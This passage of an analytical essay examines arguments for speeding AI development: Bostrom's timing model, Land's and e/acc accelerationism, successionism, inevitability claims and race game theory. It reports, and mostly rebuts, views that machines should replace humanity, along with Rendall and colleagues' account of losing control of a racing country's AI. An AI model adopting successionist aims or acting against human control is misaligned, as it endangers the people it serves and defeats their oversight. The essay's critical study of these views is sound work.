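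The two-phase model also contains Bostrom's clearest argument for acceleration. If researchers learn faster once they have AGI, reaching it sooner brings the most productive period of safety research closer. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20 percent, and research before AGI reduces it by 5 percent a year. If people could choose the pace, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. If the risk is 80 percent, the best plan is not to speed up, and to pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives on schedule. When AGI is 20 years away, though, launching ahead of schedule is best at every level of risk he tries, even 99 percent.

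He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it. Advocates of speed can't cite this advice without also accepting the pause. A developer who reached AGI quickly and deployed it straight away would face the full risk, having given up years of earlier safety work for nothing.

In another version, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is. At first they consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely, and they test the system each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. These tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

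Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because developers whose systems keep passing no longer wait out of caution. Developers in this model need a rule for acting on the results, which they couldn't use if they chose a launch date in advance.

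Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can choose the date of superintelligence, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

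### Whose interests, and which ones

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people. Bostrom's earlier work helped found the movement that cares about the far future, and Häggström was shocked to see him set that future aside. He calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom say that reckless advice was merely the result of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the analysis of future generations for later work.

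Readers on LessWrong made the same complaint, and Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also thinks governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

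That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it is less successful in defending his unqualified claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence. The comparison is appropriate only for someone who leaves out future generations.

The results change a great deal if people care even a little about future generations. One reader reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

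Another objection is that life-years leave out much of what existing people want. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, and thought AI could help people understand the world, most of which is already a mystery to them, but he admitted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. Leaving out that wish is a large gap in the life-years measure, because people can hold it purely for their own sake. A person-affecting view that counted it would have to treat extinction as worse than the same number of ordinary deaths.

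Häggström thinks most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He imagines asking someone what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to react with disbelief rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Overruling them on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want would be a kind of paternalism, and he objects to it when it means accepting a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

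An imagined reaction is weak evidence. People accept dangerous operations when the alternative is death, but those patients are already ill. A healthy 25-year-old told that ageing is a fatal condition may not feel like a heart patient, and the arithmetic doesn't show that she should.

### The problem with 97 percent

One critic challenged the 97 percent figure using a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The same calculation would then justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Yet Bostrom's gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares about the future at all, because a failed launch, unlike the killing, would leave no survivors to rebuild.

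Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on his simplest model, which shows only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are the same, and that the killing would leave a few people with everything and the rest with nothing.

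Both points are fair. But if raising average life expectancy isn't enough to make a gamble acceptable, the later models don't show that their gambles are acceptable either. They treat an 11 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 11 percent of humanity, about 900 million people. A reader who would refuse the certain deaths needs another reason to accept the gamble. One possible reason is that everyone faces the same odds, but this only helps if people would agree to those odds.

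### Living longer without superintelligence

Whether delay leads to more deaths depends on what happens in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument that dying people need superintelligence soon in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book. They agree that a good superintelligence could save the sick and the old, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built one. But they call "now or never" a false choice and think sick and dying people have better chances without a race to build it. During a delay, gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance, narrow AI can speed up the research, and doctors could preserve the brains of people who die so that later medicine might revive them.

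This reply depends largely on their estimate of the risk, and Bostrom's model conflicts with their position less than it appears to. Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99.5 percent, and the model rules out launching today if the risk is above 97 percent. If safety research reduced the risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait would be about 16 years.

The prospect of medical progress matters even to people who think the risk is much lower. If ordinary research has a chance *s* of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 percent to 97 × (1 − *s*) percent. It is about 87 percent if the chance is one in ten, and 49 percent if it is one in two. *Superintelligence 27* similarly argued that once there is even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who take the person-affecting view should fear extinction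 again, because they have much more to lose.

Bostrom models a case in which the yearly risk of death falls to 1/1,400 once AGI exists but before developers deploy it. If AGI is available today with a 50 percent risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With an 80 percent risk, it grows from 6.3 to 18 years, or to about 34 if people discount the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. He says it might even make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

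Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, even though few things would change his results more. When a reader complained about this on LessWrong, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to improve a later launch for existing people, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which gave him another reason to want any pause to come as late as possible. He also said there is a decent chance that the technology for preserving brains already works, but that hardly anybody signs up for it.

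Someone who wants to save the people now dying has a reason to speed up ageing research, whatever they think of superintelligence. Successful research would mean fewer people die during a delay in developing superintelligence, and attempting it doesn't risk extinction.

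## Acceleration for the sake of intelligence itself

A minority of accelerationists want intelligence to grow for its own sake. They reject judging a singularity by what it would do for people, the standard on which the arguments from health, wealth and longer lives are based. Some of them accept that humanity may not survive the growth.

### Capitalism as a runaway machine

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". He did not mean this as a warning. According to the 2023 Palladium essay *Make Yourself Human Again*, nothing he has written since has changed that forecast.

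Land's essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which Blaze Media dates to 2017, describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop. Where a thermostat's negative feedback corrects any departure from the set temperature, positive feedback amplifies change, as when a microphone too near its own loudspeaker builds a sound to a howl. In Land's account, trade pays for industry and industry produces more to trade. He argues that this growth has no purpose beyond itself and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

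In his interview with Land, *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê explains that a manufacturer who spends his profits on himself will lose to one who spends them on better machinery. Competition therefore forces owners to keep reinvesting, and the means of production, he says, become an end in themselves. Land thinks this process is already a form of artificial intelligence. Markets and corporate planning process information and produce decisions that no single person controls. They run on human brains for now, but AI would let them run on something faster.

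Left accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want to keep technological progress and get rid of capitalism, but Land thinks the two can't be separated, because he counts anything that keeps acceleration going as capital.

That definition makes Land's argument too easy to win. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly without private owners, and the American government built an atomic bomb in about three years. Land could call both capital, but then capital is something a government can own and direct, and it looks less clearly beyond human control. Governments have also taxed and regulated industry for two centuries without stopping its growth. Land called the Palladium essayist a monkey socialist for suggesting that the system should go on serving human purposes.

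Land took his slogan, "accelerate the process", from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Williams complained in e-flux in 2013 that Deleuze and Guattari ended up advising caution and that Land favoured acceleration without limit. Land told Lê that he didn't care what the two philosophers had wanted. He also said that he would side even with communists if they wanted to speed the process up, whatever outcome they expected.

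Land goes beyond describing this process and gives a reason to want it to continue, in blog posts that *Book review Xenosystems* discusses at length. Yudkowsky and Bostrom hold that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Land replies that all goals in nature began as means. Staying alive and gathering resources are useful to nearly any creature, and he thinks every final value in nature is an exaggeration of one of these useful drives. (A taste for sugar would be an example, since it kept our ancestors fed and people now indulge it for its own sake.) He considers intelligence the most useful means of all.

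He then imagines a pill that would make you vastly more intelligent but might change what you want. To refuse it, you would have to trust something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, and you could only work out what that was by thinking. He concludes that anyone who wants anything consistently should want more intelligence, wherever it leads.

The argument shows that people who care about getting things right should be willing to think, but not that they should make way for something that thinks better. A mother who refuses the pill because she might stop loving her children has thought about it and decided that one possible result would be a loss. The reviewer, who used to work at the institute Yudkowsky founded, would take the pill, but sees no conflict between wanting to think and wanting other things, such as friends. The reviewer also doesn't believe that Land has ruled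 out a superintelligence devoted to paperclips.

Land has lately found more reasons to think he was right. In an interview for Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* in autumn 2025, he described today's AI as a triumph of decentralised technology, because developers train language models instead of programming them and nobody knows what goes on inside. But he told Sobchak in October 2025, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that "the acceleration isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached", and that people can move with the process but cannot command it. Andreessen, whose manifesto promises that technology will make nearly everything better, lists Land as a patron saint.

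In June 2026, Lê argued in *The No-Human Future* that two groups of Land's admirers have misread the idea of accelerationism, the terrorists who claim its name and the optimists who expect technology to bring something close to paradise. In a passage quoted by Science and Culture, he says that all we can contribute to Land's future is to "simply get out of the way". Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) charges that Land's position is set up so that no reasons can count against it. The charge is fair where Land treats objections as the reflex of a species about to lose its place, since he could give that reply to any objection, good or bad.

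### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism began as a joke among friends on Twitter and had a theory within weeks. In May 2022, a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the founders had bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates, whom they saw as hall monitors holding civilisation back. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

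In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).
2. Living things are arrangements of this kind, and they replicate because more copies use up free energy faster.
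3. Intelligence helps living things find energy. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds, and because markets send resources to the useful ones, capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
4. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at all this, which means larger and smarter civilisations.
5. People should help the process along and so follow the "will of the universe" toward a "technocapital singularity".

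The last step has no special place for humans. Verdon and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence must move into other materials to spread to the stars. They compare people who insist on the human form to astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who in 2013 published a lower limit on the heat that anything must give off to copy itself. If a replicator makes copies at rate *g* and the copies fall apart into their raw materials at rate *d*, each copying must produce at least ln(*g*/*d*) units of entropy. The minimum is 6.9 units per copy when *g* is a thousand times *d*, and 13.8 when *g* is a million times *d*.

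This limit is the minimum amount of heat that must be released. England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times that minimum. A bacterium that wasted ten times as much energy would not reproduce any faster and would probably starve sooner.

The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem that compares a process with the same process run backwards. The reversal becomes exponentially less likely as the process gives off more heat, which is why eggs break but don't reassemble. But step 4 requires the odds of one future against another, such as whether someone will drop an egg or boil it, and the theorem doesn't provide those.

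England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which Verdon and bayeslord cite, is closer to what they want. It holds that driven matter can drift toward shapes that took a lot of energy to reach, because those changes are hard to undo. This applies only if the shapes are otherwise equally stable and equally easy to reach, and it concerns the energy used to reach a shape, not the energy the shape will go on to use. Driven matter can also move toward states that the driving disturbs less. In an experiment England and his colleagues reported in 2021, a group of small robots flapping their arms in a ring tended to fall into patterns in which the flapping jostled them least.

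Life may not be especially good at producing entropy. A black rock in the desert absorbs sunlight and gives it off as heat without building anything, and a forest fire uses up free energy far faster than a forest does. Land starts from the idea that living things are distinguished by the local order they maintain. The Xenosystems reviewer prefers this to e/acc's talk of a "thermodynamic god".

Even if the universe really did favour larger and smarter civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring them about. One reader of the founding text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should feed the soil. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, adherents faced with this objection tend to answer that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. That may be a reason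 to give up resisting, but it isn't a reason to help, since an inevitable outcome would happen anyway.

The founding text moves from fact to value by changing a word. It first describes life as turning free energy into entropy, but when it describes its goal, civilisation is turning free energy into "utility". Utility is whatever people (or machines) find useful. Nobody has any reason to want entropy, which is a physical quantity, and if it were the goal, the best possible future would be one in which every star has burned out.

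Verdon seems to have a better argument available. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon believes that a world with less consciousness would have less value. Many people would accept this moral premise, and it makes the thermodynamics unnecessary, because growth is then good only when it leads to more conscious life, however much energy it uses.

### Variety, and who the accelerationists are

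The founding text is stronger where it argues against central control. Verdon and bayeslord argue that regulators work from simple models of a system too complex to predict, and that letting many people try different things works better. They support this with Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more. If half the members leave 1 offspring each and the other half leave 1.2, and offspring take after their parents, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.11 in one generation. If the two halves leave 0.8 and 1.4 instead, it rises to about 1.18, a gain nine times as large.

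This is a good argument for letting people open unusual restaurants, because when one fails, it closes and its customers eat elsewhere. The argument works only if the other designs survive a failure. If a badly designed superintelligence killed everyone, it would also kill the cautious developers whose designs were better, leaving no alternatives to select. So the theorem supports variety among AI systems whose failures people can survive, but most opponents of e/acc are worried about systems whose failures people might not survive.

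*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that effective accelerationists want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system, and that they neglect social innovation. An institution's age is a poor guide to whether it works, but the second criticism is harder to answer, because a movement that values experiments in everything should also welcome experiments in rules.

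Most people who put "e/acc" after their names have probably never thought much about entropy. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents the movement as a cultural answer to people who want less growth or fear AI. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, an old Extropian welcomes it as a revival of everything his mailing list used to discuss, from mind uploading to settling space. Palladium's writer questioned accelerationists and found two camps. The naive optimists think technology has always been good for people and AI will be the best technology yet. The "honest extinctionists" think machines will replace us and we might as well get on with it.

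The two camps can campaign together for years because they want the same things in the short run, including fast chips, cheap electricity and few rules. They would split only if someone showed that the next system was likely to kill people, which would give the optimists a reason to stop.

### Mind children

Successionism is older than e/acc and has had more distinguished defenders. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented its gentlest version in *Mind Children* (1988). He saw intelligent machines as our offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. People would benefit from their work for a time, but eventually the machines would seek their own fortunes and we would fade away like aged parents.

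In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who want to stop them. Cosmists see creating such minds as close to a religious duty, and think it small-minded to refuse for the sake of one species on one planet. De Garis leans toward the Cosmists, though he expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions.

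Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), is the best-known successionist today. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes him as saying in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Google cofounder Larry Page has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist".

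Sutton returned to the subject in September 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Much of what he said was a forecast that succession will happen, but he also gave a reason to welcome it. In his account, the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people are now designing minds that can be understood and deliberately improved. He thinks we should be proud to have begun this stage, and that we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring.

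There is a strong argument for welcoming intelligent machines as our successors. Most people would be glad to have descendants a million years from now who knew far more than we do, felt joy more deeply, treated one another better and lived among the stars, even if they looked nothing like us. Our own ancestors were once fish, and hardly anyone wishes they had stayed that way. If we would welcome such descendants when they were born to us, it seems arbitrary to reject them because somebody built them. Nobody would have to be killed to make way for them. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century anyway, and people might have fewer and fewer children while the machines multiplied.

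This position is much better than the "Shiva-Singularity" that the young Yudkowsky was willing to accept, because it says what would be good about the replacement. But it is persuasive mostly because the replacement would have joy and kindness, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine has either.

### What would make their world better

The most natural reason to value the spread of intelligence is that intelligent beings can be conscious. A universe full of beings who enjoy their lives sounds better than one with a few billion people on a single planet. But it would be a catastrophe if those beings were machines that only behaved as if they enjoyed their lives and felt nothing. Verdon and bayeslord reply that there's "no need to worry", because such "zombie" minds would lose out in competition with conscious ones.

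Successionists simply assume that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. But competition selects for what a system does. If an unconscious machine can do the same work with the same resources, competition won't select against it, and if consciousness takes extra energy, competition will remove it. Bacteria and plants have thrived for billions of years, and few people think they are conscious. Any sufficiently capable mind may still have to be conscious, but giving machines control of the world before research has settled that question would be reckless even by the successionists' own standard.

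Treating knowledge as the goal avoids the problem of feeling, since a machine might discover the laws of physics without enjoying it. Lê thinks Land's real concern is knowledge of reality that doesn't flatter humans. But people value knowledge largely because it satisfies curiosity or helps somebody, and a complete account of the universe held by a system that feels nothing would do neither. Someone who still values that outcome more than eight billion living people has very unusual values.

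Goertzel included complexity as a value, under the name of growth, but complexity needs a definition. One standard measure is the length of the shortest complete description of a thing, and by that measure random noise is as complex as anything can be. Intelligence is easier to recognise, but if a mind's worth rises with its intelligence, then a clever person's life is worth more than a slow person's, and few successionists would agree with that.

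The remaining possible reason to accelerate is to continue evolution. Verdon and bayeslord point out that if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of branching into something new, we would never have existed. This is true, but our being glad to exist gave no earlier species a reason to want us. Branching also doesn't usually require the older branch to die out. Fish still live alongside the land animals that descended from them. And evolution is a grim thing to value for itself. Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", because natural selection works by killing nearly every variation. If so, people have escaped some of that hell through medicine and law, and they can keep what evolution produced without wanting the killing to continue.

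Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, tries to combine several of these answers. In June 2025 he hosted a symposium in San Francisco about the "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. His main tests are consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers. A successionist who takes such tests seriously has as much reason as anyone else to fear a careless AI launch, because a machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips would also end the evolution of minds.

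### The claims of the living

Even a worthy successor would not automatically be entitled to take our place. People alive now have projects, families and a wish to go on living, which give them claims that a better being's arrival would not cancel. Moravec's comparison with parenthood is weakest at this point. Parents fade because they age, not because their children displace them. Parents also choose to have children, whereas most people would have no say in creating these "mind children", which a few companies would build.

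Successionists can return to the peaceful version, in which nobody is killed and humanity dwindles by choice. That respects the claims of people now alive, but it also removes any reason to hurry. If the handover takes several generations, it hardly matters whether developers build the first machine in 2028 or 2048, and people living in those twenty years lose nothing if they build it carefully.

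The Xenosystems reviewer claims that the two sides agree more than they think. In the reviewer's view, a friendly superintelligence and one with the goal of making paperclips would both begin by turning most of the Earth into computing machinery, harvesting the Sun and sending probes across the galaxy, and the difference between them would probably matter only after millions of years. But the reviewer also expects machines to convert living things into simulations or tiny machines, and anyone who objects to that would disagree with the plan from the start.

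There is also no obvious need to choose between humanity and a civilisation of machines. If the machines would be worth ten and humanity is worth one, a future containing both is worth eleven. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so leaving one to people would deprive the machines of a negligible share of its energy. The Cosmist's best answer is that people could guarantee this only by keeping control of the machines, which would limit what the machines could become. But machines that had to be forced to leave us alone would not be very worthy successors.

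Page's charge that preferring humans is speciesist depends on a standard that isn't tied to any species, and Goertzel argued that we can't choose one by reason alone. Without such a standard, preferring our own kind is not a mistake. With one, we would presumably have to give a conscious machine's interests the same weight as a person's. It would then be wrong for us to enslave or torture such machines once they existed, but also wrong for them to displace us.

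## The claim that it is coming anyway

People who believe a singularity will happen whatever anyone wants can argue for haste without showing that it would be good. One argument is that technology follows its own path, so resistance only changes who reaches it first. The other is that if a careful country or laboratory slows down, a worse one will take the lead.

### A stream running into a valley

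In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the job-automation company Mechanize, argue that the course of civilisation is more or less fixed. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that physical limits determine what people can build and economic incentives make them build it, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now.

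Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

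Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. But these inventors worked legally in countries that wanted their inventions, so their cases are weak evidence of what happens when a society tries to stop a technology. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have built but didn't.

The essay's other evidence is that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, which people in the Near East had been making for well over two thousand years. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts. Circumstances can evidently delay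 an important technology by thousands of years, and hardly anyone who wants to slow AI is asking for a delay that long.

The form a technology takes can also depend on who has power. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators use electric motors instead of burning gas because the electricity industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago, not because electric refrigerators were bound to win. A choice between two designs could matter much more with AI than it did with refrigerators.

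### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

The usual examples of technologies being restrained are nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute. Nuclear weapons spread despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

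Nuclear weapons are an odd example to use for this claim. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled the six it built. Treaties, threats and promises of protection didn't abolish the bomb, but most of the countries that could have built one never did.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected other cases of people holding back a technology in a 2022 essay on slowing down AI. In 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments until they agreed on safety rules. Researchers have mostly refrained from cloning people and from cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

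The vaccine is the most telling of these cases because its potential benefits were large and people went without them anyway. But none of these technologies offered one country power over another. Biological weapons might have, and their history is less encouraging. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme.

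Restraint is hardest when a technology offers quick military or economic rewards, and advanced AI may well offer both. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology. They deny only that people can forgo it forever, and most of their opponents would be satisfied with a delay.

People were certain about accelerating progress long before computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output was doubling about every ten years and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. If coal output had kept doubling at that rate, it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew roughly tenfold.

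Fisher and Severini separate writers who think a transformation is inevitable, such as Kurzweil, from those who think it merely likely, such as Bostrom. The claim of inevitability needs far more support. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than how, and he didn't think the mechanism was important. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that current trends would have to continue and superintelligence would have to be feasible, and nobody could guarantee either. Fisher and Severini also warn that believing in a transformation creates pressure to be the first to bring it about, which may help make the belief come true.

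### Hastening the inevitable

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If the date of full automation is fixed, neither their company nor the engineers can bring it forward. But if advocacy and hard work can move the date, restraint could move it too.

One could argue that the outcome is inevitable but its timing isn't, and much of the essay reads this way. That position is consistent, but it gives no reason to hurry. Even if the outcome is inevitable, it still matters how we get there. The essay's case for haste therefore depends on the benefits it promises, such as abundance, medical cures and an end to chronic pain.

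A better reply is that one developer can speed things up more easily than it can slow them down. Suppose five laboratories would build a superintelligence in 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13 years. If one of the two leaders closes, the other still builds one in ten years. If that leader instead finds a way to finish in eight, the first superintelligence arrives two years sooner. This is a good reason for an engineer to doubt that resigning would achieve anything, but it doesn't apply to a rule that binds all five laboratories. A laboratory that speeds up also doesn't always bring the date forward, since the slowest one could finish two years earlier and still not be first.

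Developers who say that someone else would build the technology anyway must also give up some of the credit for its benefits. If another company would have built the same system at the same time, Mechanize's founders would neither have made the world more dangerous nor saved any lives by building it.

### The race as a game

According to the rivalry argument, people could slow down together, but anyone who slowed down alone would lose too much. A simple game with invented numbers shows when this is right. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or go slowly. Coming first with a system that works is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both.

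If both developers go slowly, each has an even chance of coming first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If both race, each still has an even chance, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 40 percent. If only one races, it always comes first, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, lower than when both race because it has less need to cut corners. The table gives the expected value for each side.

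| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 6.3 each | A gets 2.8, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets 2.8 | 4.2 each |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 7 instead of 6.3 if B goes slowly, and 4.2 instead of 2.8 if B races. The same is true for B, so they both race and get 4.2 each, although they could have had 6.3 each if both had gone slowly.

An agreement would help both of them, but each would gain 0.7 by secretly breaking it. Inspections would remove this temptation if the chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by the penalty, exceeded 0.7. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would need to catch more than 35 percent of cheats.

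But whether racing is the better reply depends mostly on how bad it is to come second. If second place is worth 6.5 instead of 4, each developer does best by copying the other, so an agreement can last without inspectors as long as each trusts the other to keep it. If second place is worth more than 7.5, going slowly is better even against a rival who races, because racing gains little and makes a catastrophe more likely.

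Greater danger can also make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose second place is still worth 4, but the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent when one developer races and 60 percent when both do. If the rival goes slowly, racing is then worth 5, less than the 6.3 from going slowly too. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, worth 2.8 compared with 2 for going slowly. A developer in this position should not start a race but would join one that had already begun.

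Some officials may think losing to a rival is worse than extinction, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied. But even they would gain from an agreement to go slowly, unless they feared the rival's victory at least as much as they wanted their own. For example, if second place is worth −5, both sides get 2.25 by going slowly and 1.5 by racing.

Laboratories often add that their rivals are more careless. Suppose a careful laboratory's system would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time and a careless one's 60 percent, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 40 percent if the careful laboratory competes and 60 percent if it drops out. That is a good reason to compete, unless the competition makes both laboratories hurry. If hurrying raises their risks to 40 and 80 percent, the overall risk is 60 percent, the same as if the careful laboratory had dropped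 out. The argument also depends on a laboratory being right that it is the careful one, and most laboratories probably think they are.

The companies think they are caught in a game of this kind. According to a statement that Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced, each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress everywhere at once.

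### What a race would risk

The game leaves out war, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as one of three main dangers of a race between the United States and China. The other two are that a country may race and lose, and that everyone may lose control of the winner's AI.

AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might overestimate their strength and expect to win a war. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack first, or let machines make nuclear decisions to save time. Rendall and colleagues admit that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under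 way.

A race also makes it harder to keep control of AI, because developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they don't worry about safety. Racing developers have less time for alignment research and more reason to keep their work secret. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could get far enough ahead without provoking an attack, or that its government would put alignment first if it did. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leading country to know how large its lead is, which is difficult when rivals hide their best systems.

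Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could start one. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a country racing in secret would show few public signs of it.

They think collaboration on safety research might succeed even if governments can't agree on limits. The United States told the Soviet Union how to build locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and no country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. If sharing this research halved every risk in the table, two racers would get 5.6 each instead of 4.2. But a race would also be harder to prevent, because racing alone would be safer and the gain from breaking an agreement would rise from 0.7 to about 1.9.

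### How much AI speeds up its own development

A race matters much less if superintelligence is many decades away. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have quickly moved earlier since. The intelligence explosion Good described can start only when AI does much of the work of improving AI, so evidence of how much of that work AI does is more useful than a general forecast.

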